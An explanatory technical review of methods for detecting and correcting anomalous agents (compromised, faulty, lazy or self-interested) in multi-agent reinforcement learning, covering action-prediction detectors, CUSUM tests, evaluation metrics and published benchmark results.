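# Detecting and correcting anomalous agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning

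## What an anomalous agent is and what can be corrected

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called an agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do this at once in the same surroundings, often with a common goal. Researchers want to apply it to groups of robots, self-driving cars, network routing and energy distribution.

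In a multi-agent team, the outcome depends on all the agents' actions, so one agent can make it worse for the others. An anomalous agent is one whose behaviour departs from what its team or its designers expect, whatever the cause. A detector scores each agent's behaviour and flags the agent when the score crosses a threshold. Correction is any change made in response to a flag, whether to the agent's reward, the data the team learns from, the agent's weight in learning, or its actions.

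In tests from 2022, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, in *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that one compromised agent cut the team's reward by 33% to 89.6%. However, Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, count robustness among the advantages of using many agents, since the whole system need not fail when one agent does. That is plausible for a large team whose members do interchangeable work.

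### How a team learns

In a simple example, four robots carry loads from shelves to a loading dock. Each robot has a camera that covers a few metres around it, and the camera's view is the robot's local observation. Its actions are to move, lift, put down and wait. All four robots receive +1 whenever any of them delivers a load, and a small penalty at every time step to encourage quick delivery. A robot's policy is the rule that turns its observations into probabilities over its actions, and learning means changing that rule.

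The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) describe in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*. At each step the world is in some state *s*. Each agent receives an observation that depends on *s*, and picks an action with a probability that depends only on its own history of observations and actions. The agents' actions together make up the joint action **u**. The state and the joint action determine the reward *r*(*s*, **u**) and the probability of each possible next state. The team tries to maximise the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

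All the robots receive the same reward *r*, which does not separate one robot's contribution from another's. Suppose robot A sees a load and drives away from it while robot B, out of A's sight, delivers one. Both receive the reward, and A's learning algorithm counts it in favor of driving away. Maisonhaute and colleagues use a case like this to explain the credit assignment problem, which is the problem of working out which agent, and which of its actions, earned the reward.

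Training usually takes place in a simulator or a laboratory, where the learning algorithm can use all four robots' observations and actions and a full map of the warehouse. In deployment, each robot has only its own history. Researchers call this arrangement centralised training with decentralised execution. A detector that relies on the full map may therefore lack the input it needs once the robots are deployed. Local observations can be very poor evidence about a teammate. Samvelyan and colleagues point out that in the StarCraft battles many researchers use as a test, an agent cannot distinguish a distant teammate from a dead one.

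Many algorithms also keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which they draw training examples. Each entry typically holds an observation, an action, the reward that followed and the next observation. Replay sampling is the rule for how often each entry is drawn. If robot 3 had a bad wheel on Monday, the entries from that day can still shape the team's policy on Thursday, after the wheel has been repaired.

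All four robots are learning at the same time, so each robot's surroundings keep changing as its teammates' policies change. In this field, this is called non-stationarity. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper is the best reply to an opponent who always plays rock, but only until the opponent learns something new. Non-stationarity also makes anomalies harder to detect, because any record of normal behaviour goes out of date as the team improves. A robot that has just learned a better route departs from that record as clearly as one that has lost its way.

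### Four causes and one symptom

A compromised agent has an adversary controlling its actions or observations. A faulty agent has broken down by accident, for example because of a jammed motor or a dirty camera. A lazy agent functions properly but has learned to contribute little because it receives the shared reward anyway. A self-interested agent also functions properly, and may work hard, but it pursues its own reward, which only partly overlaps with the team's. In a foraging task described by Maisonhaute and colleagues, for example, each agent is rewarded only for the resources it collects itself. An agent can therefore gain more by first collecting the resources nearest to the other agent, even if the whole job takes longer.

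Suppose robot 3 stops in the middle of an aisle and stays there. Robot 2 would observe the same behavior whatever the cause. An intruder may have ordered robot 3 to block the way, its motor may have failed, it may have learned that the other three deliver enough loads without it, or it may have a private incentive to save its battery.

A fifth possibility is that nothing is wrong. Learning agents have to explore, which means trying actions that currently look inferior, or they would never find better ones. Landolt, Würsch and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* that exploration may lower rewards during learning. Perhaps robot 3 lets two loaded robots pass by waiting, and the team is about to discover a useful traffic rule. A correction that punished every odd action would teach the agents not to make such discoveries.

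Exploration by one agent also makes it harder to judge the others. An agent can choose the right action and still receive a low reward because a teammate was exploring. Hysteretic learning addresses this with two learning rates, a larger one for outcomes that raise the agent's estimate of an action's value and a smaller one for outcomes that lower it. The agent then doesn't abandon a good action after a few low rewards caused by its teammates. A detector that judges agents by the rewards that follow their actions probably also shouldn't flag an agent after only a few low rewards.

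A detector may correctly detect a fault without identifying its cause. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested detectors on a single agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. In one test, the engine control jams and keeps repeating an old command. The detector that best separated jammed runs from normal ones measured only how unusual the craft's position and motion were, and a craft with a jammed engine soon ends up in unusual places. It didn't compare the command with what the engine did. Mittag and colleagues warn against treating this result as a diagnosis of the actuator. An attacker who issued the same bad commands would presumably have produced much the same score. Telling these causes apart requires more information, such as a log that records both the policy's commands and what the robot's motors did.

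### Where a correction can act

Designers can intervene at five points between an agent's behaviour and its effect on the team.

- They can change the reward. A reward adjustment subtracts a penalty from what the flagged robot earns, or pays a bonus for better conduct. It works only through learning, so the robot must still be in training, and it must have a reward term of its own besides the shared one.
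- They can change the replay sampling, so that the team draws experience involving the flagged robot less often. (Or more often, if the aim is to teach the others to cope with it.)
- They can change the agent's weight in the policy update. After each batch of examples the algorithm nudges the numbers that make up a policy, and a weight of 0.1 on the flagged robot's examples shrinks their part of the nudge to a tenth. The data stay in the buffer but count for less.
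- They can step in on actions or messages. A supervisor program replaces the robot's chosen action with a safe one, or its teammates discount what it reports. This can work in deployment, without any retraining.
- They can remove the agent, in which case the rest need policies that still function in a smaller team.

The right correction depends on the cause of the anomaly, which detectors usually don't identify. A penalty may get a lazy robot moving, but it can't fix a burnt-out motor, since no policy the robot could learn would turn the wheels. It also can't stop an intruder who overrides the robot's policy. Removing the robot deals with the intruder, but if the robot is only lazy, the team loses a working machine.

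The learning algorithm also affects whether a correction can target a single agent. Some teams use parameter sharing, in which all agents run one policy trained on everyone's experience. An anomalous robot's data then alter every robot's behaviour, and a penalty meant for one robot changes the policy of all four. Corrections also change the behaviour and data that the detector uses next, which creates a feedback loop.

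### How to score a detector

The true positive rate, or hit rate, is the share of anomalous cases that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of normal cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a single pair of rates describes the detector at only one threshold. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The AUC equals the chance that the detector ranks a random anomalous case above a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Detection delay is the number of time steps between the start of the anomaly and the first flag.

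When anomalous agents are rare, a detector can score well on these measures even though most of its alarms are false. In a team of 100 agents with one anomalous agent, a detector with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false positive rate flags, on average, 0.95 anomalous agents and 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 normal ones. Only about 16% of its flags (0.95 out of 5.90) are correct, so if every flagged agent were corrected, about five in six corrections would be applied to normal agents. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% raises the share of correct flags to only about 49%. The AUC does not show this problem because it does not depend on how rare anomalies are.

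A detector with a high AUC can also be slow to raise an alarm. Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors against nine kinds of disturbance, from noisy sensors to gradual mechanical wear. The detector with the highest average AUC, 0.874, compares each movement of the spacecraft with the predictions of a learned model. It was also the slowest of the eight, taking 272 steps on average to raise an alarm, where 334 meant that it never raised one. It was slow because its threshold was set to the highest score it had given on a held-out set of normal runs. A simpler detector, which computes summary statistics over a sliding window of recent steps, had a slightly lower AUC of 0.839 but took only 49 steps.

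With thresholds low enough to catch 95% of the disturbed time steps, both of these detectors also flagged about 38% of the normal ones. Put 38% into the example of the 100 agents and the detector flags about 38 of them, with roughly one flag in forty correct. (The comparison is loose, because the 38% counts time steps and not agents.)

Mittag and colleagues also found that a detector can score well without detecting anything. One reached an AUC of 0.81 on runs with no disturbance, because its scores tend to rise towards the end of a run and the anomalies in the benchmark always start a third of the way in. When they compared disturbed and normal steps from the same moment of the run, that detector's average AUC across the real disturbances fell from 0.90 to 0.54. The benchmark has one agent, one game and a policy that no longer learns, so its ranking of detectors may well not carry over to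 teams. The timing problem surely affects teams too, and is probably worse for them, because the behaviour of a team in training drifts all the time.

### The usual test environments

Much of the evidence on anomalous agents comes from a few simulated worlds. In foraging grids, agents move around a two-dimensional board and collect things, each with a handful of possible actions. In particle worlds, moving dots with continuous actions have to coordinate and sometimes signal to one another. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), based on the video game StarCraft II, is richer. Samvelyan and colleagues built it because most papers at the time relied on one-off toy problems, which made progress hard to measure. Each agent controls one unit, a soldier or machine, in a battle against an army controlled by the game's scripted program. SMAC has 14 scenarios, with teams of 2 to 27 agents. A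 unit can see to a distance of nine and shoot to a distance of six, and the team earns a shared reward for damage, kills and victory.

The number of agents is the most visible source of complexity. If each agent has 10 possible actions, a team of *N* agents has 10^*N* joint actions. Partial observation is another source, but it makes a task harder for the team only under certain conditions. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) calls partial observation meaningful when one agent observes something that is relevant to another agent's choices and that the other neither knows nor can infer. Randomness matters at least as much. If a battle always starts the same way and every action always has the same effect, some fixed sequence of moves will do as well as any policy could, without using observations.

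Ellis and colleagues trained agents in SMAC that received only their own identity number and the current time step, with no information about friends or enemies. These blind agents won as often as agents with full observations on several maps, and still won often on others. Across the two learning algorithms tested, they failed entirely on only four of the 14 maps. In a separate test, the researchers used the time step alone to predict the value that the learning algorithm assigned to a normally trained team's situation. The error was between 5 and 10% of the average value for most of a battle.

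This finding is a serious caveat for detectors, many of which predict what a normal agent will do next and flag large departures. If normal agents on a SMAC map repeat nearly the same actions in every battle, a detector can memorise the sequence and flag any deviation from it. A high AUC on such a map could then reflect the sameness of the battles more than an ability to predict how a sensible agent responds to events. Agents with observations did clearly better overall, so the finding doesn't prove that ordinary SMAC teams play by rote, but a detector's result on one of the easy maps still needs confirmation in a less predictable setting.

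SMAC's successor, SMACv2, is the natural benchmark to consider. It randomizes unit types and starting positions for every battle, with teams of 5, 10 or 20 agents, and the blind agents failed to learn a good policy on any of its maps. Larger teams alone did not lower the standard algorithms' win rates, but giving the enemy extra units lowered them sharply.

A still harder variant restricts what teammates know about each other's targets. Only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to see it from then on, and in the recommended setting no teammate sees that enemy for the rest of the battle. Standard algorithms struggled to reach even modest win rates in this variant. A detector that relied on a teammate's observations would also struggle, because an agent correctly attacking an enemy that the teammate cannot see would appear to be firing at nothing.

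## Teammates that predict each other's actions

A robot that works with the same teammates over time can learn what each of them usually does in a given situation. Suppose robot 2 expects robot 3 to drive on with a probability of 70% when the aisle ahead is empty. If robot 3 turns back once, that means little, but if it does so repeatedly, something has probably changed. Action-prediction detectors measure how far an agent's actions depart from its teammates' predictions. They can learn from records of a team working normally, so their designers don't need an example of every fault or attack. Teammates monitor each other because an agent under an adversary's control may not report on itself.

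### From a probability cut-off to a normality score

Lischke, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *LSTM-Based Anomalous Behavior Detection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built an early detector from two stages of LSTMs, neural networks that retain information from one time step to the next. The first stage was trained on a set in which about half the examples came from attacks, and it sorted data into normal and anomalous. The second stage took the data classed as normal and predicted how likely each agent was to take each possible action. The detector flagged any action an agent took that had a predicted probability below 0.10 in worlds with five possible actions, or below 0.05 in a StarCraft map with nine.

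The detector caught between 83 and 99% of the anomalies, depending on the setting. Its alarms were much less reliable when attacks were infrequent. When the adversary was active for only a quarter of the episode, 28 to 39% of the alarms were correct in five of the six settings. Lischke and colleagues attribute this to training on balanced data and testing on unbalanced data. The detector also needed every agent's observations and actions in one place, which a deployed team often can't supply.

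A fixed cut-off can also flag an action that is as likely as any other. If a network assigns equal probability to twelve actions, each has a probability of about 0.08, and a cut-off of 0.10 would flag all of them. An unlikely action is suspicious only if some other action was much more likely.

Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built that comparison into their score. Their method also needs no labelled attacks or central observer. Once the agents have finished learning and their policies are fixed, each agent trains a recurrent network, similar to an LSTM, to predict a particular teammate's next action from the agent's own observations. The network outputs a probability for every action the teammate could take.

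Once the teammate has acted, its action receives a score:

*z* = log(probability of the action taken / probability of the likeliest action)

The logarithm is natural. *z* is 0 when the teammate takes the action the network rated most likely, and negative for any less likely action. When the network is uncertain about the next action, it gives all actions similar probabilities, so *z* is close to 0 whatever the teammate does and the step provides little evidence. The normality score is the average of *z* over a window of the most recent steps. An agent flags its teammate when this average falls below a threshold.

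Suppose robot 2's network predicts that robot 3 will drive on with probability 0.7, wait with probability 0.2, and turn back with probability 0.1, and (to keep the arithmetic simple) repeats this prediction at every step. Driving on scores log(0.7/0.7) = 0, waiting scores log(0.2/0.7) = −1.25, and turning back scores log(0.1/0.7) = −1.95. With a window of five steps and a threshold of −1, robot 2 flags robot 3 when the average of its last five scores is below −1. If robot 3 turns back twice and drives on three times, the average is −0.78 and robot 2 doesn't flag it. If it turns back three times and drives on twice, the average is −1.17 and robot 2 does. Four waits and one drive also cross the threshold, with an average of −1.002.

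These settings would cause too many false alarms in practice. A healthy robot 3 that acted with those probabilities would average about −0.45, but about 6.5% of its five-step windows would fall below −1 by chance. Over a long episode, robot 2 would very probably flag it at some point. Lengthening the window to 20 steps would cut that 6.5% to less than 0.1%.

Short windows can make detection slower, because keeping false positives at 1% then requires a very low threshold, which an attack takes longer to reach. Kazari and colleagues found this on one of their StarCraft maps. Long windows can also delay detection, because they average recent evidence with old. If the average runs over the whole episode and robot 3 has behaved normally for 20 steps, it has to turn back 12 times in a row before the average falls below −1.

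### Results with discrete actions

The 2023 tests used two SMAC maps, with teams of five and ten agents. They also used Tag, a particle world where three agents hunt a prey, and a foraging grid where five agents collect four food items. An adversary either took over one agent's actions or tampered with its observations, and the teammates scored that agent using an average over the whole episode.

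When the adversary chose actions to minimise the team's reward, the AUC was 1 on both SMAC maps, 0.980 in Tag and 0.979 on the foraging grid. When it tampered with observations, the AUC was 0.999 on both SMAC maps, 0.960 in Tag and 0.873 on the grid. On the ten-agent SMAC map, where battles can last 150 steps, detection took fewer than ten steps on average, with almost no false positives.

Detection took up a larger share of the episode in Tag, where episodes last only 25 steps. The method works well when the predictor gives some actions a tiny probability, because an attack that picks one of them stands out at once. This happens in SMAC, where a unit has more than ten possible actions, but Tag has only five, and they all look about equally likely in the first few steps. The near-perfect SMAC figures may also partly reflect how repetitive battles are on some of the maps.

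Results are also likely to be worse in real use, where a team would have to watch every agent. In these experiments, the researchers chose the victim and had its teammates watch it. Watching every agent would raise the chance of a false alarm. If each of ten agents independently had a 1% chance per episode of being falsely flagged, nearly 10% of normal episodes would produce at least one false alarm.

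### Continuous actions

A motor accepts any speed within a range, so a network cannot list the possible actions and assign each a probability. Designers could divide the range into intervals, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of action dimensions. Three intervals in each of nine dimensions make 19,683 combinations.

In *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025) have the network predict a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve extended to several dimensions. The network outputs a mean μ, which is the expected action, and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each dimension of the action varies and how the dimensions vary together. A nine-dimensional action requires 54 outputs.

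The score keeps its earlier form, with probability densities in place of probabilities. A Gaussian density is highest at its mean, so the likeliest action is μ, and most of the formula cancels:

*z* = −½ (*a* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a* − μ)

Here *a* is the action taken. The expression after −½ is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far *a* lies from μ relative to the predicted spread. In one dimension, it is the square of the number of standard deviations between *a* and μ. If robot 2 predicts a speed of 0.5 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.1, a speed of 0.8 is three standard deviations off and scores −4.5. With a less precise prediction, where the standard deviation is 0.3, the same speed would score only −0.5.

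The covariance also lets the detector account for how parts of an action normally vary together. Suppose a walking robot's two knee motors usually speed up and slow down together, with a correlation of 0.9. The score is about −0.5 if both run one standard deviation fast, but −10 if one runs fast and the other slow by the same amount. A detector that treated the motors as independent would score both cases −1.

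A healthy agent's score has the same expected value at every step, however tight or vague the prediction. Shifting and rescaling the action turns its *d* dimensions into independent standard normal variables *y*₁, …, *y*_*d*, and the squared Mahalanobis distance is then *y*₁² + … + *y*_*d*². Each square has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the sum has a mean of *d* and a variance of 2*d*. Multiplying the sum by −½ multiplies its variance by ¼, so the result has a mean of −*d*/2 and a variance of *d*/2.

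The expected value of the discrete score, by contrast, varies with the prediction. It is −0.45 when the predicted probabilities of three actions are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but 0 when the three are equally likely. A low average might therefore come from a run of unusual situations or from an unusual agent.

Measured averages for healthy agents were very close to the predicted values. One environment averaged −2.010 against an expected −2, and the environment with the largest absolute gap averaged −4.441 against −4.5. Kazari and colleagues take this as support for the Gaussian assumption, but it is weaker support than it looks, because any distribution with the predicted mean μ and covariance Σ would average −*d*/2, whatever its shape. The predicted variance, *d*/2, does depend on the Gaussian shape, so comparing variances would be a stricter test.

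The distribution's shape can matter a lot. Suppose robot 3 always steers round a pillar, half the time to the left and half to the right, and robot 2 can't predict which way it will go. A single Gaussian would put its peak in the middle, so driving straight into the pillar would get a perfect score of 0. Kazari and colleagues acknowledge that distributions with several peaks would be a problem, and suggest that environments that produce them might need a centralised detector, since the observer's own view evidently contains too little information about what its teammate sees.

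### The cumulative sum test

Because the score's normal average is fixed, the detector only has to detect shifts away from it. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, does this by adding up deviations over time. In *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria*, Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán (2025) studied games in which an adversary can tamper with a public signal that players use to choose their strategies. They showed that a generalised CUSUM is asymptotically optimal for detecting a certain class of these attacks. That result doesn't automatically apply to a team of learned policies, but it makes CUSUM a sensible choice.

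The two-sided version keeps two running totals, both starting at 0. With *m* = −*d*/2 for the expected score and σ = √(*d*/2) for its standard deviation, each step updates them as follows:

- low total = max(0, previous low total + (*m* − *z*)/σ − slack)
- high total = max(0, previous high total + (*z* − *m*)/σ − slack)

The slack is a small constant that absorbs ordinary fluctuations. A healthy agent's deviations average zero, so subtracting the slack keeps pulling both totals back towards zero. The detector flags the agent when either total passes its threshold.

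A walking robot with *d* = 4 has *m* = −2 and σ = √2 ≈ 1.414. Suppose a fault makes its score settle at −6. The deviation at each step is then (−2 + 6)/1.414 = 2.83, and with a slack of 0.5 the low total grows by 2.33 per step. The total goes from 2.33 to 4.66, 6.98, 9.31 and then 11.64, so it crosses a threshold of 10 at the fifth step. A long healthy record before the fault would make little difference, because the total can't fall below 0. This is the main advantage over a long average.

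The high total flags agents that are too predictable. No score can exceed 0, so an agent that takes exactly the predicted mean action at every step deviates upwards by (0 + 2)/1.414 = 1.41. With the slack subtracted, its high total grows by 0.91 per step and passes 10 at the eleventh step. Healthy agents normally scatter around the prediction, partly because their policies may be random and partly because they react to things the observer can't see. An agent that has lost this scatter may have stopped responding to its own observations, or someone may be steering it so that it looks normal. It may also have become steadier for some harmless reason, which the test can't distinguish from the other two causes.

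### Results with continuous actions

The 2025 tests used four environments from PettingZoo, a collection of multi-agent test worlds. In Multiwalker, five two-legged robots carry a package. Tag is the earlier hunting game with continuous movement. In World Comm, a team of four chases an opponent that can hide in forests. In Pistonball, ten pistons rise and fall to move a ball across the screen. For the table below, the adversary made one agent follow a policy trained to minimise the team's reward ("worst-case"), act at random, or take slightly altered versions of its normal actions ("nudged"). The discrete method is the 2023 detector with each action dimension divided into intervals.

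| Environment (reward without attack) | Attack | Team reward | AUC, Gaussian with CUSUM | AUC, discrete method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker (−12.7) | worst-case | −107.6 | 0.996 | 0.972 |
| | random | −75.6 | 0.995 | 0.855 |
| | nudged | −42.7 | 0.674 | 0.566 |
| Tag (101.8) | worst-case | 64.9 | 0.993 | 0.948 |
| | random | 68.1 | 0.843 | 0.893 |
| | nudged | 90.4 | 0.653 | 0.858 |
| World Comm (37.6) | worst-case | 26.7 | 0.995 | 0.821 |
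| | random | 30.4 | 0.677 | 0.713 |
| | nudged | 34.7 | 0.884 | 0.913 |
| Pistonball (228.6) | worst-case | 83.1 | 0.999 | 0.758 |
| | random | 202.1 | 0.997 | 0.970 |
| | nudged | 215.1 | 0.581 | 0.554 |

The Gaussian detector has an AUC of at least 0.993 against the worst-case attack in every environment tested. Its AUC was only 0.677 against random actions in World Comm, although these cut the team's reward by 19%, about two-thirds of the damage done by the worst-case attack. Against nudged actions in Multiwalker, which did about a third of the worst-case damage, its AUC was 0.674. These results don't quite support Kazari and colleagues' conclusion that only attacks with very limited impact can stay even partly hidden. More damaging attacks are generally easier to detect, but a team could still lose a good deal of reward to an agent that this detector struggles to pick out.

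The discrete method did better against random and nudged actions in both Tag and World Comm. The researchers' explanation for nudged actions is that a slight change barely moves the Gaussian score but can push an action into another interval with a much lower probability. It is less clear why the discrete method also did better against random actions.

Detecting those random actions depends heavily on the full covariance. When the researchers made the predictor treat action dimensions as independent, its AUC against random actions fell from 0.99 to 0.73 in Multiwalker and from 0.84 to 0.53 in Tag. The dimensions were highly correlated in healthy agents, and a predictor that ignores these correlations has to allow a wide spread, within which random actions look ordinary. Predictors using Beta or Dirichlet distributions reached an AUC of at most about 0.54 in the three environments where the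 researchers tried them.

CUSUM helped more against some anomalies than others. Replacing it with a window average lowered the AUC for random actions from 0.995 to 0.68 in Multiwalker and from 0.997 to 0.83 in Pistonball, but the AUC for the worst-case attack stayed at 0.97 or above in every environment. CUSUM also needs a well-chosen slack. Against random actions in Multiwalker, a slack of 0.5 gave an AUC of 0.99, while 0 gave 0.85 and 1 gave 0.55. The experiments used a slack of 0.5 in two environments, 0.75 in Tag and 0.05 in Pistonball. Choosing the slack would be harder for a designer who doesn't know what kind of anomaly to expect.

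At a very low false positive rate, the detector caught the high-impact attacks in under five steps on average, and immediately in Multiwalker. This average leaves out missed attacks, whereas the 2023 figures include them, counted as lasting until the end of the episode, so the delays aren't directly comparable. The detector also worked with two victims at once in Multiwalker and Pistonball, where the AUC was between 0.983 and 0.998 even though a detection counted as a success only if it caught both victims.

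In another comparison, each agent looked for anomalies in its own observations, without predicting any agent's actions. The AUC in Multiwalker and Tag ranged from 0.5 to 0.61, which is close to guessing, even though a misbehaving teammate does disturb what the others observe. The method also couldn't have identified which agent was misbehaving.

### What the predictors need

The predictors learn what a teammate does under its finished policy, so a team that resumed learning would eventually have to retrain them. In the 2025 tests, training them took 5,000 episodes in two environments and 20,000 in the other two.

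This dependence on the finished policy also means that the method can detect only departures from what an agent learned to do. If an agent was lazy during training, its teammates trained their networks on its idleness, so that idleness will score as normal. The same is true of an agent that was self-interested throughout training. Action prediction is therefore suited to detecting compromised agents and faults that appear after training. To detect lazy agents, designers need some measure of contribution.

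The 2025 paper also assumes that at least one agent has access to each agent's sequence of actions, and that who can observe whom never changes. An observer may be able to infer actions from changes in position, which is reasonable for drones or cars that track each other. These assumptions fit the warehouse poorly, because its robots keep passing in and out of each other's view. Other detectors, such as *BARD-MARL* (2026), which was built for teams whose members send each other messages, use different signals.

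An observer that can see its teammate's actions still has to know enough about the teammate's situation to predict them. In both KTH papers, an adversary that knows the detector generally has to do less damage to stay hidden, except on the foraging grid, where it did full damage at a detection rate of only about 0.2. Kazari and colleagues suggest that this exception may arise because the agents' observations have too little in common for one agent to predict another, or because the task demands such exact cooperation that a tiny change in one agent's behaviour ruins it.

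A more practical problem is the number of predictors. In the 2023 scheme, every agent keeps one for each teammate, so a team of 10 needs 90 and a team of 100 needs 9,900. The 2025 paper tried training one predictor for each watched agent and giving a copy to all its observers, which reduces these totals to 10 and 100. Sharing predictors changed the AUC by less than 0.04 in either direction. However, it requires observations of the same size and some symmetry between the agents' viewpoints. Each agent must also still run a separate prediction for every teammate it watches.

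### Prediction without a Gaussian

*Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel, 2025) drops the Gaussian assumption and uses a normalizing flow, a neural network that learns to transform a simple distribution into a complicated one, so it can represent several peaks. The robots spread out to monitor an area, and each moves towards the best position in the patch of ground closest to it. An antagonist exploits this by heading for a spot it wants to control, which drives the other robots away from that spot. The network predicts each robot's next movement from the layout of the area and the positions of all the robots.

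The researchers compared three ways to use these predictions to decide whether a robot was an antagonist. Flagging a robot after a single improbable movement produced too many false positives, because every robot occasionally makes one. Counting the improbable movements worked better, but it missed an antagonist that reported false positions, because that robot's only improbable movement was the apparent jump when it switched back to reporting its true position. Averaging the logarithm of the predicted probability over all the robot's movements gave the best overall results, since one extremely improbable movement can greatly lower the average. In simulations with 3 to 20 robots, this criterion detected at least 80% of each of five kinds of antagonist with fewer than 5% false positives. Results with real robots were similar but slightly worse, and the average sometimes missed the robot that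 reported false positions, because its jump was shorter in the small test area.

Averaging also let an anomalous agent lose its flag. One aggressive antagonist was flagged early on, then made enough normal movements to raise its average back above the threshold. A designer could prevent this by making flags permanent, but then false positives would never be cleared.

The KTH papers measured false positives only in episodes without an attack. During an attack, healthy teammates react to the victim and may end up in situations absent from the predictors' training data, where they could look anomalous themselves. Wenger and colleagues tested this in their surveillance study, where every test scenario contained an antagonist and the healthy robots around it had to adjust to its movements. The false positive rate still stayed below 5%, probably in large part because the network took every robot's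 position into account. Those robots followed a fixed rule, though, and a learned policy may react much less predictably when a teammate's behavior puts it in an unfamiliar situation.

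## Finding the faulty agent when its effects spread

In any team whose members depend closely on each other, the agent that looks most anomalous may be responding sensibly to a fault elsewhere. For example, a traffic light stuck on one phase can keep sending cars east faster than the next junction can clear them. The longest queue may then form at that next junction, and an engineer who looked only for the worst queue would send the repair crew there instead of to the faulty light.

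A faulty agent's effects may also spread through messages. Pina and De Silva (2025), in *Exploring Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Under Agent Malfunction*, trained teams of four agents to cut down trees on a grid, with and without learned messages between them. After 500,000 training steps, one agent began to act at random. Rewards fell sharply in every team and did not recover unless the agent did. The researchers suggest that the faulty agent's messages confused its teammates, which could not identify it. But the results fit a simpler explanation about as well. Some trees fall only if all four agents work on them at once, so one random agent lowers the team's reward even if the others can identify it. The teams with messages also stayed slightly ahead of those without.

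### Two measures of a suspicious controller

Almond Murimi's *BARD-MARL* looks for anomalous agents in simulated road grids, where each agent controls the traffic lights at one junction. The agents use BayesG, a method from Duan, Lu and Xuan's *Bayesian Ego-graph Inference for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Each agent receives the density, queue lengths and waiting times on its incoming lanes, and chooses which directions get a green light. Its reward is the scaled, negated count of halted vehicles on those lanes.

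BayesG also learns a probability for each link between a controller and a neighbour. At every step, it randomly keeps or drops each link according to its probability, and the controller uses information only from neighbours whose links are kept. Training rewards links that improve traffic but penalises probabilities that move away from a preset default, so a link's probability tends to end up far from the default only if that helps control the traffic.

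Murimi's first measure is how far a controller's link probabilities are from the default, which is 0.2. For a link with probability *q*, the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*q* log(*q*/0.2) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/0.8)

The divergence is 0 when *q* is 0.2, about 0.22 when *q* is 0.5, and 1.15 when *q* is 0.9. Murimi adds up the divergences over a controller's links, averages the total over the run, and treats a controller with a high average as suspect.

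The measure describes which information a controller uses, not how much its neighbours rely on it. A controller whose lights have jammed may still process its inputs normally, while its healthy neighbours may change their link probabilities in response. Duan and colleagues found that when congestion builds up in one area, controllers upstream of it strengthen their links, which helps them hold traffic back. This useful behaviour could make them look suspicious. The total also depends on the number of links, so a junction in the middle of the grid, with four neighbours, can score higher than a corner junction with two.

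The second measure comes from what Murimi calls a policy graph, which describes a single agent's behaviour. The method first sorts all the agents' observations into eight groups of similar traffic conditions. Each node in a graph pairs one of these groups with an action, such as "long queue from the north, north–south green". An arrow connects two nodes when the agent moved from one to the other in consecutive steps, and is weighted by how often that happened.

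The graph for a four-phase controller can have up to 32 nodes, or up to eight if the controller is stuck on one phase. The detector summarises each graph with features such as size, density and the variety of transitions. It adds simple statistics about the agent, including its average reward and how often it chose its most frequent action.

The Isolation Forest algorithm then compares the agents. It repeatedly splits them at random values of random features and gives high anomaly scores to agents that end up alone after few splits. Because it compares agents within one run, it needs no record of normal behaviour, unlike the detectors that predict teammates' actions. However, most of the agents must be normal and reasonably alike.

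Murimi combined the two measures in two ways. The first rescales the link divergence and the graph's anomaly score to between 0 and 1 and averages them. The second puts each agent's graph features and link statistics into one list and runs a single Isolation Forest on these lists.

### Which faults the measures catch

Murimi introduced the faults after training, in 10, 20 or 30% of the controllers. Some controllers always chose the same phase, and others received inverted queue readings or readings with random noise. In the coordinated attack, several controllers aimed for the same phase together. The table gives the AUC averaged over the three percentages, first for a 5-by-5 grid of 25 agents and then for a 10-by-10 grid of 100.

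| Detector | Inverted readings | Noisy readings | Fixed phase | Coordinated phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both measures, one forest | 0.636 / 0.571 | 0.488 / 0.541 | 0.592 / 0.905 | 0.607 / 0.889 |
| Both measures, averaged | 0.752 / 0.388 | 0.530 / 0.411 | 0.364 / 0.742 | 0.392 / 0.721 |
| Policy graph only | 0.589 / 0.503 | 0.541 / 0.524 | 0.584 / 0.895 | 0.602 / 0.880 |
| Link divergence only | 0.719 / 0.331 | 0.538 / 0.348 | 0.289 / 0.340 | 0.324 / 0.341 |
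| Observation z-score | 0.620 / 0.628 | 0.511 / 0.607 | 0.337 / 0.705 | 0.380 / 0.713 |
| Lowest reward | 0.500 / 0.500 | 0.500 / 0.500 | 0.500 / 0.500 | 0.500 / 0.500 |

The best results came from the large grid with 10% of controllers anomalous, where the single forest reached an AUC of 0.982 for both fixed and coordinated phases. Murimi gave the detector the true number of anomalous agents, so it flagged the ten controllers it ranked most anomalous. On average, between seven and eight of those ten were correct. With 20 or 30% anomalous, the AUC averaged about 0.87 for fixed phases and 0.84 for coordinated ones. One would expect this drop with Isolation Forest, since 30 controllers stuck on one phase no longer stand out as rare.

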